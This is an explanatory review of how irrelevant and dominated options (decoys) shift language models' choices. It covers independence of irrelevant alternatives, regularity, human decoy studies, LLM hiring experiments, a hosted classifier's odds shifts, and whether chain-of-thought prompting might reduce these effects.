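# Chain-of-Thought Prompting and the Effect of Irrelevant Options on Language Models' Choices

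## Irrelevant options, dominated options and chain-of-thought prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. A language model is a program, like the one behind ChatGPT, that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The technique might make models' choices from lists more consistent, because those choices can shift when someone adds an option that should make no difference. For example, a hospital hiring a nurse might care equally about experience in clinical decision-making and patient care. Candidate A has 3 years of clinical decision-making and 6 of patient care, candidate B has 6 and 3, and candidate C has 2 and 5.

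C should not get the job, because A has a year more of both kinds of experience. Choice researchers say that A dominates C, and call C a dominated option, because A is no worse on any attribute and better on at least one. An attribute is a dimension of comparison, such as price or years of experience. B does not dominate C, since C has 5 years of patient care and B has 3. A and B each have 9 years of experience in total, so a recruiter who weighs the two kinds equally has no reason to favour either. That was true before C applied, and it is hard to see why C's application should change it.

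The added option (C) is the decoy, the option that dominates it (A) is the target, and the target's rival (B) is the competitor. The example comes from Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*. They gave two OpenAI models similar choices and found that both tended to pick the target more often when the decoy was included.

### What should stay the same when the list grows

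P(A; {A, B}) is the probability that a chooser picks A from a list of A and B. For a model, this is the share of times it picks A when a researcher repeatedly asks the same question.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA, is a strict rule about what may happen to these shares. It holds when adding C leaves the ratio of the other two probabilities unchanged:

P(A; {A, B, C}) / P(B; {A, B, C}) = P(A; {A, B}) / P(B; {A, B})

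People can still choose C some of the time, but C must draw its share from A and B in proportion to their old shares. If C ends up with a share c, then A and B must each keep their old share times (1 − c). Statisticians like the rule because it simplifies their work. Betancourt (2026) shows in *Discrete Choice Modeling* that an analyst who knows the ratios for a full list can calculate the shares for any shorter list without new data.

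Regularity is weaker. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, state it for any option x and any list S that forms part of a longer list T:

P(x; S) ≥ P(x; T)

Under regularity, adding options to the list can lower an option's probability or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. A chooser who satisfies IIA also satisfies regularity, because 1 − c is never more than 1, but a chooser can satisfy regularity without satisfying IIA. Castillo (2017), in *The attraction effect and its explanations*, describes regularity as the weakest consistency requirement for probabilistic choice, so violating it is serious.

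To illustrate how the rules differ, suppose A and B each get 50% of choices when they are the only candidates, and then C applies.

| Shares of A / B / C after C applies | Ratio of A to B (was 1) | IIA | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 / 40 / 20 | 1 | holds | holds |
| 48 / 32 / 20 | 1.5 | broken | holds |
| 60 / 35 / 5 | 1.7 | broken | broken |

If A and B start at 50/50 and adding C changes the shares to 48/32/20, C has taken 2 points from A and 18 from B. The ratio of A's share to B's has changed, which violates IIA, but neither share has risen, so regularity holds. If the shares become 60/35/5 instead, A has gained 10 points from the addition of a worse option, which violates both rules.

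Not all writers use the ratio version of IIA. Valkanova and Yordanov, for example, say that irrelevant additions should not influence how often a chooser picks an option. Read literally, even a 40/40/20 split would fail that test, simply because C was sometimes chosen. The ratio version is more useful here because it distinguishes a decoy that is only chosen some of the time from one that changes how often the other options are chosen relative to each other.

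### Attraction, compromise and similarity

A context effect is any change in choice caused by the other options or the setting rather than by the options being compared. The attraction effect, often called the decoy effect, is a rise in the target's share of choices when a decoy is added, as in the nurse example. A move from 50/50 to 60/35/5 is an attraction effect, but a move from 50/50 to 48/32/20 is not, because A's share fell from 50 to 48.

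That definition is strict, and researchers sometimes use a looser one without saying so. Castillo separates the two. The looser test leaves out the two-option list and compares a list containing a decoy for A with a list containing a decoy for B, to see whether each candidate does better alongside its own decoy. Let C′ be a candidate with 5 and 2 years, whom B dominates and A does not. If the shares are 48/32/20 with C and 32/48/20 with C′, the looser test finds an attraction effect even though regularity holds throughout. Two studies can therefore both report "the attraction effect" when their results differ considerably in severity.

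The compromise effect can occur without a dominated option. If C is replaced with a candidate D who has 1 year of clinical decision-making and 8 years of patient care, no candidate dominates another, but A is now in the middle, between B and D. If A's share of choices rises for that reason, the increase is a compromise effect.

In the similarity effect, a new option takes its share mainly from the option it resembles. Betancourt works through the standard example, in which commuters split evenly between driving and taking a blue bus until the bus company adds a red bus, identical except for the paint. IIA requires the ratio of drivers to blue-bus riders to stay at 1, and since nobody cares about paint, the two buses must also draw equally. Each option must therefore get a third of the commuters, which means that a third of the drivers would switch to the bus because of its colour. Sensible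 commuters who drove before would keep driving, and the bus riders would divide evenly between the two colours, giving 50/25/25. The ratio of drivers to blue-bus riders would then double, violating IIA even though nobody had made a mistake.

So violating IIA does not prove bad reasoning. Betancourt adds that the proportional answer can also be right, depending on what the new option offers. For example, the second bus might shorten the wait and persuade some drivers to switch.

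Regularity is harder to violate sensibly, though people can do it. Huber and colleagues repeat an example from earlier work about a diner who never orders the most expensive dish. Adding an even more expensive dish lets the diner order the one that used to be the most expensive, so that dish becomes more likely to be chosen. The diner's rule depends on the whole menu, and a hospital that simply wants the most experienced nurse has no such rule. The decoy result is also odd because C resembles A much more than it resembles B. The similarity effect would therefore predict that adding C makes A less likely to be chosen, but under an attraction effect A becomes more likely to be chosen.

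### How people respond to decoys

Researchers found the attraction effect in people long before they tested language models for it. Huber and colleagues asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, film and television sets, giving two numbers for each option. In one beer set, the target cost $1.80 a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50, the competitor cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70, and the decoy cost $1.80 and had a rating of 40. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. The target's share was 53% without the decoy and 56% with it. Huber and colleagues attributed the small difference to students repeating their earlier answers. When they compared separate groups of students, the target's share rose by about 9 percentage points on average, and it rose in 18 of 24 cases.

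The size of the effect varied with the attributes on which the decoy was worse than the target. Decoys that were worse only on the target's weak attribute, like the beer with a rating of 40, added 13 points. Decoys that were worse only on its strong attribute added 4 points, and decoys that were worse on both, like Candidate C compared with A, added 8.

In 2014 two groups of researchers questioned how widely these findings apply. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) found no attraction effect in any of 19 studies in which people could see, taste or otherwise grasp at least one attribute without reading a number. In one study, people chose between cherry and grape Kool-Aid, and adding a half-strength grape decoy cut the share choosing normal grape from 53% to 39%. This is the opposite of an attraction effect, though the drop was just short of statistical significance.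 The effect did appear when the odds of a gamble were given as numbers. When people chose between a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516, 14% took the riskier gamble, and adding a 23% chance of $507 as a decoy doubled that to 28%. When a shaded wheel showed the same odds, the decoy raised the share only from 24% to 26%.

Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, tried 91 times to produce the effect across 23 product classes and got 11 reliable results. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions shrank the effect considerably, which fits the wheel experiment.

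In defense of the effect, Valkanova and Yordanov cite a 2014 response by Huber's group and conclude that the effect reproduces consistently when experimenters keep the main features of the original design. They also cite a 1999 hiring study that found it when people judged candidates on video, without any numbers. Castillo had participants choose among gambles for real money and found an effect roughly half as large as earlier work had reported. On balance, the human effect looks real but sensitive to format, and a prompt that lists two numbers for each candidate uses the format that favors it most.

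The decoy effect is small outside the laboratory. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, analysed 3.6 million wine purchases at a British grocery chain. They took quality ratings from the app Vivino and inferred which wines were on the shelf from other customers' purchases in the same store that day. For pairs of popular wines in which one was cheaper and the other better, they checked whether one dominated the average of the other wines available. Shoppers favoured the dominating wine by roughly 1%. The effect was much weaker among frequent wine buyers, perhaps because they already knew what they liked.

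Two details limit what the wine data can prove. The "decoy" was an average over several wines, all of which sold, rather than a single option that nobody wanted. Devine and colleagues also counted only purchases of the two wines in each pair, so their result concerns the ratio between them, which is relevant to IIA, but cannot show whether regularity failed.

In 1982, Huber and colleagues listed several possible reasons why decoys affect people's choices, one of which is that they offer a way to save effort. Comparing A with the decoy, C, is easy because A is better on every attribute, while comparing A with B is hard because each is better on something. People who want to save effort may make only the easy comparison and choose A without weighing it against B. If something similar happens inside a language model, making the model do more work before it answers should reduce the decoy's effect.

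### Answering directly and reasoning first

The prompt in the nurse example ends by asking for a direct answer, meaning only the letter of the chosen candidate, with no written steps before it. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out steps before it answers. Jason Wei and colleagues described the technique in 2022, using prompts with worked examples for the model to imitate. The same year, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues showed that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" could raise accuracy without any examples. In Wei's early tests, the technique helped only models of about 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), and most models under 10 billion did worse with it than without it.

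Most models now go through instruction tuning, further training that teaches them to follow requests, often with the help of human ratings. Many also write out their reasoning without being asked, which makes it harder to compare chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers.

Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured this problem by giving 29 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) questions in mathematics, logic and language. They obtained each direct answer in two ways. The first was to ask for the final answer alone. The second was to force a direct answer by writing its opening into the model's reply and cutting the reply off after 16 tokens, the word pieces in which models read and write. Even when told never to show any working, the models ran past 16 tokens a third of the time.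 Not all of that extra text was reasoning, but on mathematics questions nearly two thirds of the long answers contained a step towards the solution.

The measured benefit of chain-of-thought depends on whether the direct answers used for comparison were merely requested or forced. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Ariel and colleagues found that chain-of-thought improved the accuracy of Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from the Chinese company Alibaba, by 2.7 percentage points over requested answers and 16.0 points over forced answers. These tests involve no decoys, but the same problem applies to comparing a "direct" choice of nurse with a reasoned one. If the direct condition already contains some reasoning, the two conditions will look more alike than they should.

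Developers train newer reasoning models to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and a thinking mode is the setting that turns this on. Researchers measure the reasoning in tokens, which are units of text. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) names OpenAI's o-series, DeepSeek-R1 and the thinking versions of Claude and Qwen as models with a controllable budget of reasoning tokens, so an experimenter can vary the amount of reasoning. The paper does this for six biases, none of them a decoy effect. It distinguishes the budget, which is a maximum, from the number of tokens the model actually uses, since a model may not use its whole budget.

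Ariel and colleagues note that the current flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reason by default and reject requests to turn reasoning off. An experimenter who wants a direct answer from these models can ask for one or try writing the start of the reply. Otherwise, the experimenter can only compare less reasoning with more.

### Measuring the shift

The usual measure is the bias score, which is the target's share of choices with the manipulation minus its share without it. In the nurse example, the manipulation is adding C. A move from 50/50 to 60/35/5 gives a bias score of +10 points. A move to 48/32/20 gives −2, even though B has lost nine times as many points as A. The score is therefore good at detecting violations of regularity but can miss violations of IIA. A study that reports only this score may classify a model as unbiased even when the ratio of A to B choices has changed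 substantially.

The order of the options can also distort the bias score, because language models tend to favour certain list positions and letters regardless of the options' content. For example, a model might always pick the first candidate listed. If a researcher lists B before A in the two-candidate prompt, then A, B, C in the three-candidate prompt, A's share rises from 0 to 100%. This gives a bias score of +100, even though the candidates' experience played no part in the choice.

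Averaging the results over every order keeps position bias from being mistaken for an attraction effect. Valkanova and Yordanov did this, using both orders of two candidates and all six orders of three. For the model that always picks the first name, averaging gives A half of the choices without the decoy and a third with it, so the bias score is about −17 while the ratio of A to B stays at 1. Position bias can still make an attraction effect hard to detect, because a model that chooses mostly by position spreads its choices evenly over the candidates, leaving few that the decoy can affect.

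Varying the order of the options matters more when models reason before choosing. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports estimates of position bias in four small models, with and without chain-of-thought, on a scale where zero means no bias. For Meta's Llama 3.1, the estimate rose from 0.17 to 2.63 when the model explained itself before choosing. For Qwen 3, it went from 0.31 to −1.14, so the bias changed direction and grew. The other two models also showed stronger position bias when they reasoned first. If an experimenter kept the options in one fixed order while switching from direct answers to chain-of-thought, position bias could change the target's share by a large amount, and the experimenter could wrongly conclude that reasoning had changed the decoy's effect.

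A fair test therefore needs to present the same candidates in every order, ensure that the model gives its direct answers without reasoning first, and calculate a bias score for each way of answering. Comparing the two scores shows whether reasoning before answering reduces the shift that an irrelevant option causes.

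## Evidence that an irrelevant option changes what models choose

The nurse vacancy is one of six jobs in Valkanova and Yordanov's 2024 hiring study. They used properly dominated decoys and put the candidates in every possible order, which meets most of the requirements of a fair test, but they collected only direct answers. The two models they tested are also several generations old. The results show that the attraction effect can occur in a language model and which details make it stronger or weaker, but they give much less evidence about how large the effect is in a model released this year.

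### Six jobs and a one-letter answer

The other five jobs were full-stack developer, welder, mechanical engineer, social psychologist and house cleaner, a mix of white-collar and blue-collar work and of jobs that people associate with men and with women. The prompt told the model that each job's two qualifications were equally important. For four of the six jobs, both qualifications were years of experience, with the same numbers as in the nurse example. For the engineer and the psychologist, one of the two was a degree. The target had a PhD and 3 years of experience, the competitor had a bachelor's degree and 6 years, and the decoy had a master's degree and 2 years. The target beats the decoy on both, while the competitor has more experience than the decoy but a lower degree.

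The prompt asked the model to act as an experienced and fair recruiter and to reply with one letter. With GPT-3.5, the researchers could read the probability of each letter directly. GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023 version) did not provide those probabilities, so the researchers sampled 100 answers for each of the six candidate orders and counted the 600 results.

Adding the decoy raised the target's share in all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and in every job except mechanical engineer with GPT-4. The average rise was larger for GPT-4. Valkanova and Yordanov measured the change in the target's own share, so a positive score means that the choices violated regularity as well as IIA.

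There are some reasons for caution about the effect sizes. The researchers designed the target and the competitor to be equally attractive, but in a few jobs the target's share differed noticeably from 50% even without a decoy. They suspect that the order of each candidate's two qualifications, which they did not vary, may have mattered. The order of the candidates mattered a great deal, and GPT-4 often gave nearly the same answer every time for a given order. In the nurse example, adding the decoy raised the target's share from almost nothing to almost 100% when the candidates were listed as decoy, competitor, target. A change of nearly 100 points in one order adds about 16 points to an average over six orders, so a moderate average effect can come from very large changes in a few orders.

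Position bias alone cannot explain the result. When results are averaged over the candidate orders, position bias would lower the target's share when a third candidate is added, but in this study the share rose.

### Where the decoy sits and whom it resembles

Valkanova and Yordanov then varied the decoy across every combination of values that a candidate could have, such as 1 to 8 years of each kind of experience. Some of these decoys were better than the target and would normally be the right choice, so the prompt described them as lacking a work permit that the job required. Choice researchers call an attractive but unavailable option a phantom decoy.

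The resulting maps are fairly orderly. Adding a candidate dominated by the target helped the target, and adding one dominated by the competitor helped the competitor. Phantom decoys had a similar but less consistent effect. Adding a candidate worse than both, such as a nurse with 2 years of each kind of experience, made little difference. This counts against the idea that a longer list simply confuses the model, because a candidate with 2 and 2 lengthens the list just as much as one with 2 and 5.

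The most effective position for the decoy depended on the kind of attribute. When both qualifications were measured in years, decoys that were strictly worse than the target had the strongest effect. (In the 1982 experiments of Huber and colleagues, business students responded most to decoys that were worse only on the target's weak attribute.) When one qualification was a degree, the strongest decoys had the same degree as the target. This also explains the odd result with the engineer. When the researchers gave the decoy the target's PhD, GPT-4 picked the target significantly more often in that case too.

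GPT-4 also showed strong signs of the compromise effect, and GPT-3.5 showed weaker ones. For example, adding a candidate with 1 year of clinical decision-making and 8 years of patient care raised the target's share. When the added candidate was the most balanced of the three, the target's share dropped markedly. GPT-3.5 generally responded to decoys in a limited region of the map. GPT-4, the more capable model, was easier to sway. It responded to a wider range of decoys, and its bias varied more.

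In a further experiment, the researchers replaced "their" with "his" or "her" in the descriptions, gave the target and the competitor opposite genders, and varied the gender of the decoy. With GPT-3.5, a decoy of the target's own gender helped the target significantly more than a decoy of the other gender, and in two of the jobs a male decoy lowered a female target's share. Valkanova and Yordanov conclude that the decoy worked only when the genders matched, but they also observe that a male target almost always gained from a decoy of either gender. With GPT-4, the decoy's gender made no significant difference on average. It made none in three of the jobs, and in the other three the decoy tended to work better when its gender matched both the target's and the gender people associate with the job.

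Gender does not affect which candidate dominates which. If it still changes how strongly the decoy affects choices, then similarity itself between the decoy and the target matters, perhaps because two similar candidates are easier to compare. Huber and colleagues suggested much the same about people.

### A long warning that did not reliably help

Valkanova and Yordanov tried to counter the decoy effect by warning the model about it. Their text named the effect, explained the terms target, competitor and decoy, and worked through an example of three interpreters with different certificates in German and English. It ended by advising the model to settle the hiring criteria first, compare the candidates in pairs, ignore any candidate whom another one dominates, and take time over the decision.

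On average, the warning made no significant difference for either model. With only six jobs, the statistical test could detect only a large and consistent change, so a modest benefit remains possible. For GPT-4, the warning reduced or reversed the attraction effect for the house cleaner and the social psychologist but slightly increased it for the other jobs. The researchers also tried four descriptions of the recruiter's role, from a bare "You are an expert recruiter" to a paragraph about meticulous and impartial evaluation, and found no significant difference among them.

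The format of the test limits what this failure can show. The warning recommended pairwise comparisons and patience, but the prompt required a single-letter answer, so the model couldn't write the comparisons down and had to do any comparing within the computation of one token. A person given the same advice and half a second to answer might not do much better. Valkanova and Yordanov list the limited reasoning abilities of language models among the limits of their study, name chain-of-thought prompting as a possible improvement, and say that they did not test it.

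They also point out that this matters to recruiters because an applicant's own old CV, still in the database and listing less experience than the new one, can act as a decoy. An applicant who knew about the effect could also submit a slightly worse fake CV alongside a genuine one.

### Every added option moves the odds a little

A hiring decision between two evenly matched candidates is easily tipped, and it involves only one kind of added option. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, asked more broadly whether adding *any* option changes the odds between the options already there. They tested Jev, a commercial model that classifies text. The caller sends a message, a question and a list of options, and Jev returns a probability for each option. It writes no text and therefore no reasoning.

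They pre-registered the study, fixing their five hypotheses, test items and analysis code before collecting the data. It took 299,463 calls and cost less than seven dollars. Most of the messages were requests to a bank or to a general assistant, each with a known correct label, and a smaller set of news articles served as a control. For each message, they asked Jev to choose between the correct label and its rival, the wrong label that Jev rated highest. They then added a third option and checked whether the odds between the first two had changed. Under IIA, those odds should stay the same.

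They measured the shift in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm. A shift of 1 nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72, and a shift of 0.2 nats multiplies them by about 1.22. In the nurse example, going from 50/50 to 48/32/20 is a shift of 0.41 nats, and going from 50/50 to 60/35/5 is a shift of 0.54 nats.

Jev gives slightly different probabilities when it receives the same call twice, so some shift would appear even if the added option had no effect. To correct for this noise, Rajput and colleagues ran every list twice. The squared difference between two identical runs is, on average, twice the noise variance of one run. They therefore added the squared differences for the short and long lists, halved the sum, and subtracted the result from the squared shift. They took the shifts from the 647 messages, about a quarter of the total, for which Jev gave the correct label and the rival each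 a probability of at least 5%.

| Option added | Typical size of shift (nats) | Average direction (+ is towards the correct label) | Top choice changed (all banking messages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated news topic | 0.20–0.23 | +0.05 | 5.6% |
| Random label from the same set | 0.20–0.21 | +0.03 | 5.8% |
| Label resembling the correct one | 0.26–0.31 | +0.01 | 5.3% |
| Label resembling the rival | 0.24–0.32 | +0.10 | 5.4% |
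| Paraphrase of the rival | 0.43–0.52 | +0.36 | 14.7% |

Every kind of added option moved the odds between the two labels by more than the noise, which was 0.15 to 0.17 nats. Jev gave the unrelated news topic at most 0.1% of the probability, but adding it still moved the odds by about 0.2 nats, enough to turn an even split into 55/45. The typical size ignores direction. Some messages moved towards the correct label and others away from it, so the first two rows have sizeable shifts but averages close to zero.

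For most practical decisions these shifts are small. Repeating an identical call changed Jev's top choice about 1% of the time, and adding an ordinary option changed it 5% to 6% of the time. When the two labels were close contenders for a message, adding the option changed the top choice 14% to 16% of the time.

### Similarity, and no sign of attraction

Rajput and colleagues conclude that Jev shows a similarity effect and no attraction effect. Adding a label that resembled the rival label reduced the rival's probability, which raised the log odds of the correct label over the rival by 0.10 nats. An attraction effect would have lowered them.

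The evidence for the similarity effect is only half complete, because a label resembling the correct one should have hurt the correct one but had no measurable effect on average. These figures come from lists that put the new option last. When it came first, a label resembling the correct one moved the odds towards the correct one by 0.10, as attraction would predict, and a label resembling the rival moved them in the same direction by 0.18, as similarity would predict. Neither effect can produce both results. A general push towards the correct label whenever a third option is present would fit them better, although the researchers saw only faint signs of such a push from unrelated options.

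A bigger reason not to set this result against the hiring study is that labels do not have attributes like years of experience. A label fits the message well or badly, and one that resembles the rival usually fits worse than both the rival and the correct label. Its closest match in the hiring study, if there is one, is the nurse with 2 and 2, whom both other candidates beat and who had little influence on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Rajput and colleagues list tests of dominated options and regularity as future work. Their study is strong evidence that Jev violates IIA, but it provides little evidence about decoys in the strict sense.

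The paraphrase test is a version of the red-bus problem, which Rajput and colleagues trace to a 1960 book review by the economist Gerard Debreu. The correct label corresponds to the car, the rival label to the blue bus, and a reworded copy of the rival to the red bus. Without the copy, the correct label had 65.6% of the probability on average. If IIA held, the copy would have drawn from both labels in proportion to their probabilities, reducing the correct label's share to about 49%. If Jev treated the copy and the rival as the same option, the correct label would have kept its 65.6%, and the two versions of the rival would have split the rest equally.

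The correct label kept 64.0%, so Jev came close to the sensible answer on that point. But the copy received 12.4% and the original wording 23.6%, although they mean the same thing. Breaking IIA was right here, as it was with the buses.

The shift also grew with the length of the list. When the list was padded with unrelated options, the shift was 0.26 nats at 4 options, 0.68 at 32 and 1.02 at 255, with no sign of levelling off. Padding with labels from the same subject had a smaller effect, reaching 0.80 at 255. A shift of 1 nat can lower a probability of 70% to 46% or raise it to 86%. With many unrelated options, the shift also changed direction, moving the odds against the correct label, and accuracy fell by about four points.

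### One yes/no question per option

If the problem comes from seeing the options together, one solution is to judge each option separately. Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a yes/no question about each label and compared the probabilities of "yes". They could ask all of these questions in one call because they had already checked that questions in the same call do not affect each other. Adding up to 128 unrelated questions changed the average probability of the correct label by less than 0.0006.

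Asking a separate yes/no question about each label removed almost all of the dependence on the list. No added option moved the ratio between two labels by more than 0.02 nats. However, picking the label with the highest "yes" gave the correct answer 8.7 percentage points less often than showing Jev the whole list. With 128 options, accuracy was 69.3% with separate questions and 84.9% with the list. The researchers recommend using the list to pick an answer, and separate questions when the probabilities have to be comparable between lists.

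They ran two other models on the same task, and the results support the same conclusion. Kev-4B scores each option separately by design, and its odds shifted by only 0.01 to 0.03 nats. Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a small general language model that had all the options in its prompt, was far less stable than Jev. Its odds shifted by 0.70 to 1.10 nats when one option was added. Kev-4B was slightly more accurate than Jev with two options and clearly less accurate with 255.

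The loss of accuracy may not carry over to hiring. Jev's task has a correct answer, and seeing the options side by side evidently helps to find it. There is no correct choice between a nurse with 3 and 6 years and a nurse with 6 and 3, so scoring each candidate separately might remove the decoy's influence without making the choice much worse. Valkanova and Yordanov did not test this.

### Other models and other tasks

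A year before the hiring study, *Instructed to Bias* found an attraction effect in language models using products with a price and a quality rating, and linked the strength of the effect to instruction tuning. *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models* (Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, 2025) tested several GPT models for the similarity, attraction and compromise effects, and for the repulsion effect, in which a decoy lowers the target's share, as the weak grape Kool-Aid seemed to do with people. All four effects appeared consistently, though the decoy positions that produced each one differed somewhat from those in humans.

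These results show whether the effects are present, but not how large they are. Xie and colleagues also asked the models for suggestions and for an analysis of pros and cons, as an ordinary user might, and the answers still depended on the other options. Writing out pros and cons, a loose form of reasoning in text, did not eliminate the context effects here.

Irrelevant options also change how models rank the other options. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, gave five models 1,140 multiple-choice exam questions and asked each to rank the four answers from best to worst. The researchers then removed one answer, asked again, and scored how similar the two rankings of the remaining three were, with 100 for identical rankings. When they removed a wrong answer, the scores ranged from about 65 for Llama 3 to about 81 for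 GPT-4o.

Not all of that is a failure of IIA. Replacing the letters A to D with numerals, which should not affect the ranking, was enough to lower the similarity of two rankings to between 87 and 93. Removing an answer also moves the answers after it up the list, and the same models were strongly affected by position. GPT-4o picked the same winner from a pair in both orders only about two thirds of the time. Zhao and colleagues did not average over orders in the removal test, so their scores combine the effect of removing an answer with the effect of moving the others.

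A similar problem affects models that judge other models' answers. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 models rank three answers to the same prompt, then replaced one answer and checked whether the other two had switched order in the ranking. When the replaced answer was listed last, the other two switched in 7.1% of cases for the 70-billion-parameter model and 10.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model. When it was listed first, they switched in 13.5% and 17.0% of cases. The replacement did not move the other two answers in the list, so a change of position cannot explain the reversals. Rajput and colleagues also found a larger effect from an option at the top of the list, in their tests with paraphrases and similar labels.

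Counting reversals misses cases where a judge becomes much less sure of its favourite but does not change it. Unlike the Jev test, this test does not measure how often the order would have reversed on a second try with the same three answers. The third answer is also not a controlled decoy, since it may be better or worse than the other two.

The same problem affects researchers who use surveys to compare a model's distribution of answers with a population's. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, explains that removing one answer option can change the odds between the remaining ones. The figures given are illustrative rather than measured, and the models are 2022 versions of Google's PaLM.

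### Models from 2025 and 2026

The broadest test of IIA in recent models is in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. It covers twelve models available in June 2026, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and others. None had a thinking mode, and all were limited to a one-token answer. The models chose between two investments described by expected return and risk. The experimenters then added a third investment with a lower return and a higher risk than either.

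The study turns the result into an index. If D is the change in the log-odds between the first two options, in nats, then

index = 2 / (1 + e^|D|)

An index of 1 means that the relative preference between the two good options did not change. The shift from 50/50 to 48/32/20 would score 0.80, and a shift of 1 nat would score 0.54. Of the study's six consistency tests, the models did worst on this one and on one that checked whether they treated two identical investments alike regardless of label. Yet they were near perfect at preferring an investment that was better on both counts, and at ranking investments without contradictions. They could evidently identify the bad option, but adding it still changed how strongly they favoured one of the good ones.

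This differs from the hiring study, in which adding a candidate worse than both others had little influence. The measures may explain part of the difference, because log-odds show small changes that are barely visible on a map of choice shares. The studies also used different models and tasks, so their results do not clearly conflict.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* points out that a shift in the strength of a preference becomes visible in a model's choices only when the model is close to indifferent. A shift of 0.4 nats turns an even split into 60/40, but it turns 95/5 into about 93/7. Both studies fit this pattern. The hiring study deliberately put its models close to indifference, and Jev's top choice changed nearly three times as often on contested messages as on all messages. An irrelevant option is therefore most likely to decide the outcome when the real options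 are nearly equal. This makes each such error less serious, though a nurse can still lose a job because of it.

Decoys also seem to work on agents, models that operate a website or a computer for a user. Kevin Bösch studied this in 2025, and *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, reports that the decoy effect carries over to such agents. The 2026 paper's own experiment put six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, into a simulated online grocery shop. It tested preselected products and social cues rather than decoys, and the agents were susceptible to both. These are also context effects, but they come from how the shop presents its products, while the list of products stays the same.

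The evidence that models violate regularity, meaning that adding a worse option makes a better one more popular, comes mainly from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo choosing between invented job candidates. Work on other GPT models and on agents also supports this, but does not show that the effect is equally strong there. Violations of IIA are documented much more widely, from the GPT-3.5 generation to the twelve models of June 2026, and in Jev, which is not a chatbot. None of the measured shifts came from a model running in a thinking mode.

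## The view that models err because they reason too little

Most of the models in these experiments had to answer directly, with little chance to reason. They may therefore have taken a shortcut that let the decoy affect their choices. If so, a model with room to work through the whole comparison should give the same answer whether or not Candidate C applies.

### The work in a full comparison

A thorough recruiter reads each candidate's score on every qualification, multiplies it by that qualification's importance, adds up the results for each candidate and picks the highest total. With n candidates and k qualifications, this takes n × k readings, n × k multiplications, n totals and n − 1 comparisons. For the three nurses, with two qualifications each, that is 6 readings, 6 multiplications, 3 totals and 2 comparisons. Comparing two hotel rooms that differ in seven ways takes 14 readings.

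A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. It can do some of the work while it processes the prompt, but a model that replies with one letter can't write "A: 3 + 6 = 9" and use the 9 later. Chain-of-thought prompting lets it write out such steps. Without them, the model may take a shortcut. It might follow one attribute and ignore the other, or compare only the easiest pair of options and choose the better one, which is the effort-saving explanation that Huber's group suggested for people in 1982.

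These shortcuts respond differently to a decoy. A chooser who looks only at patient care picks A, who has 6 years, and still picks A after C applies with 5. A chooser who looks only at clinical decision-making picks B both times. A model that follows one attribute may be choosing badly, but adding a dominated option doesn't change its choice, because a dominated option never comes first on any attribute. The easiest-pair shortcut does produce an attraction effect, because no pair is easy to compare until C applies, and A wins the comparison with C.

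Supporters of this view have to show that models take a shortcut that makes option A look better when the irrelevant option C is present. Evidence that models take shortcuts in general is not enough.

### Counting ranks instead of years

*Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026), a paper in economic theory, gives an exact description of one such shortcut. It models a consumer who does not pay full attention to every attribute and uses only the order of the options on each attribute, not the amounts. Each attribute a has an attention parameter γ(a), which is at most 1. The paper is about consumers and contains no experiments with people or language models.

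Basu Mallik and colleagues compare two rules. Under their multiplicative rule, an option gets credit only for the attributes on which it ranks first. C does not rank first on any attribute, so adding it halves the probabilities of both A and B and leaves their ratio unchanged. They prove that this rule satisfies regularity as long as the relevant attributes stay the same. It can produce an attraction effect only if the decoy changes which attributes are relevant.

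Their additive rule gives credit for every rank. On each attribute, the worst of n options gets 1 point, the next worst gets 2, and the best gets n. If V(x, a) is the number of points that option x gets on attribute a, the probability of choosing x is

P(x) = 2 / (n(n + 1)k) × Σ γ(a) V(x, a)

where the sum runs over the k attributes. Any probability left over goes to choosing nobody.

In the nurse example, let attention be 0.6 for patient care and 0.9 for clinical decision-making. With two candidates, A gets 2 points on patient care and 1 on clinical decision-making, so its probability is (2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.9) / 6 = 0.35. B's is (1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.9) / 6 = 0.40. When C applies, A gains a point on both attributes because it beats C on both. B gains a point only on clinical decision-making because C beats it on patient care. A's probability is now (3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.9) / 12 = 0.30, which is higher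 than B's at (1 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.9) / 12 = 0.275.

| Candidates | A | B | Third candidate | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 35% | 40% | – | 25% |
| A, B and C (2 and 5 years) | 30% | 27.5% | 17.5% | 25% |
| A, B and D (1 and 8 years) | 25% | 27.5% | 22.5% | 25% |

The leading option changes in this way whenever patient care gets less attention than clinical decision-making but more than half as much.

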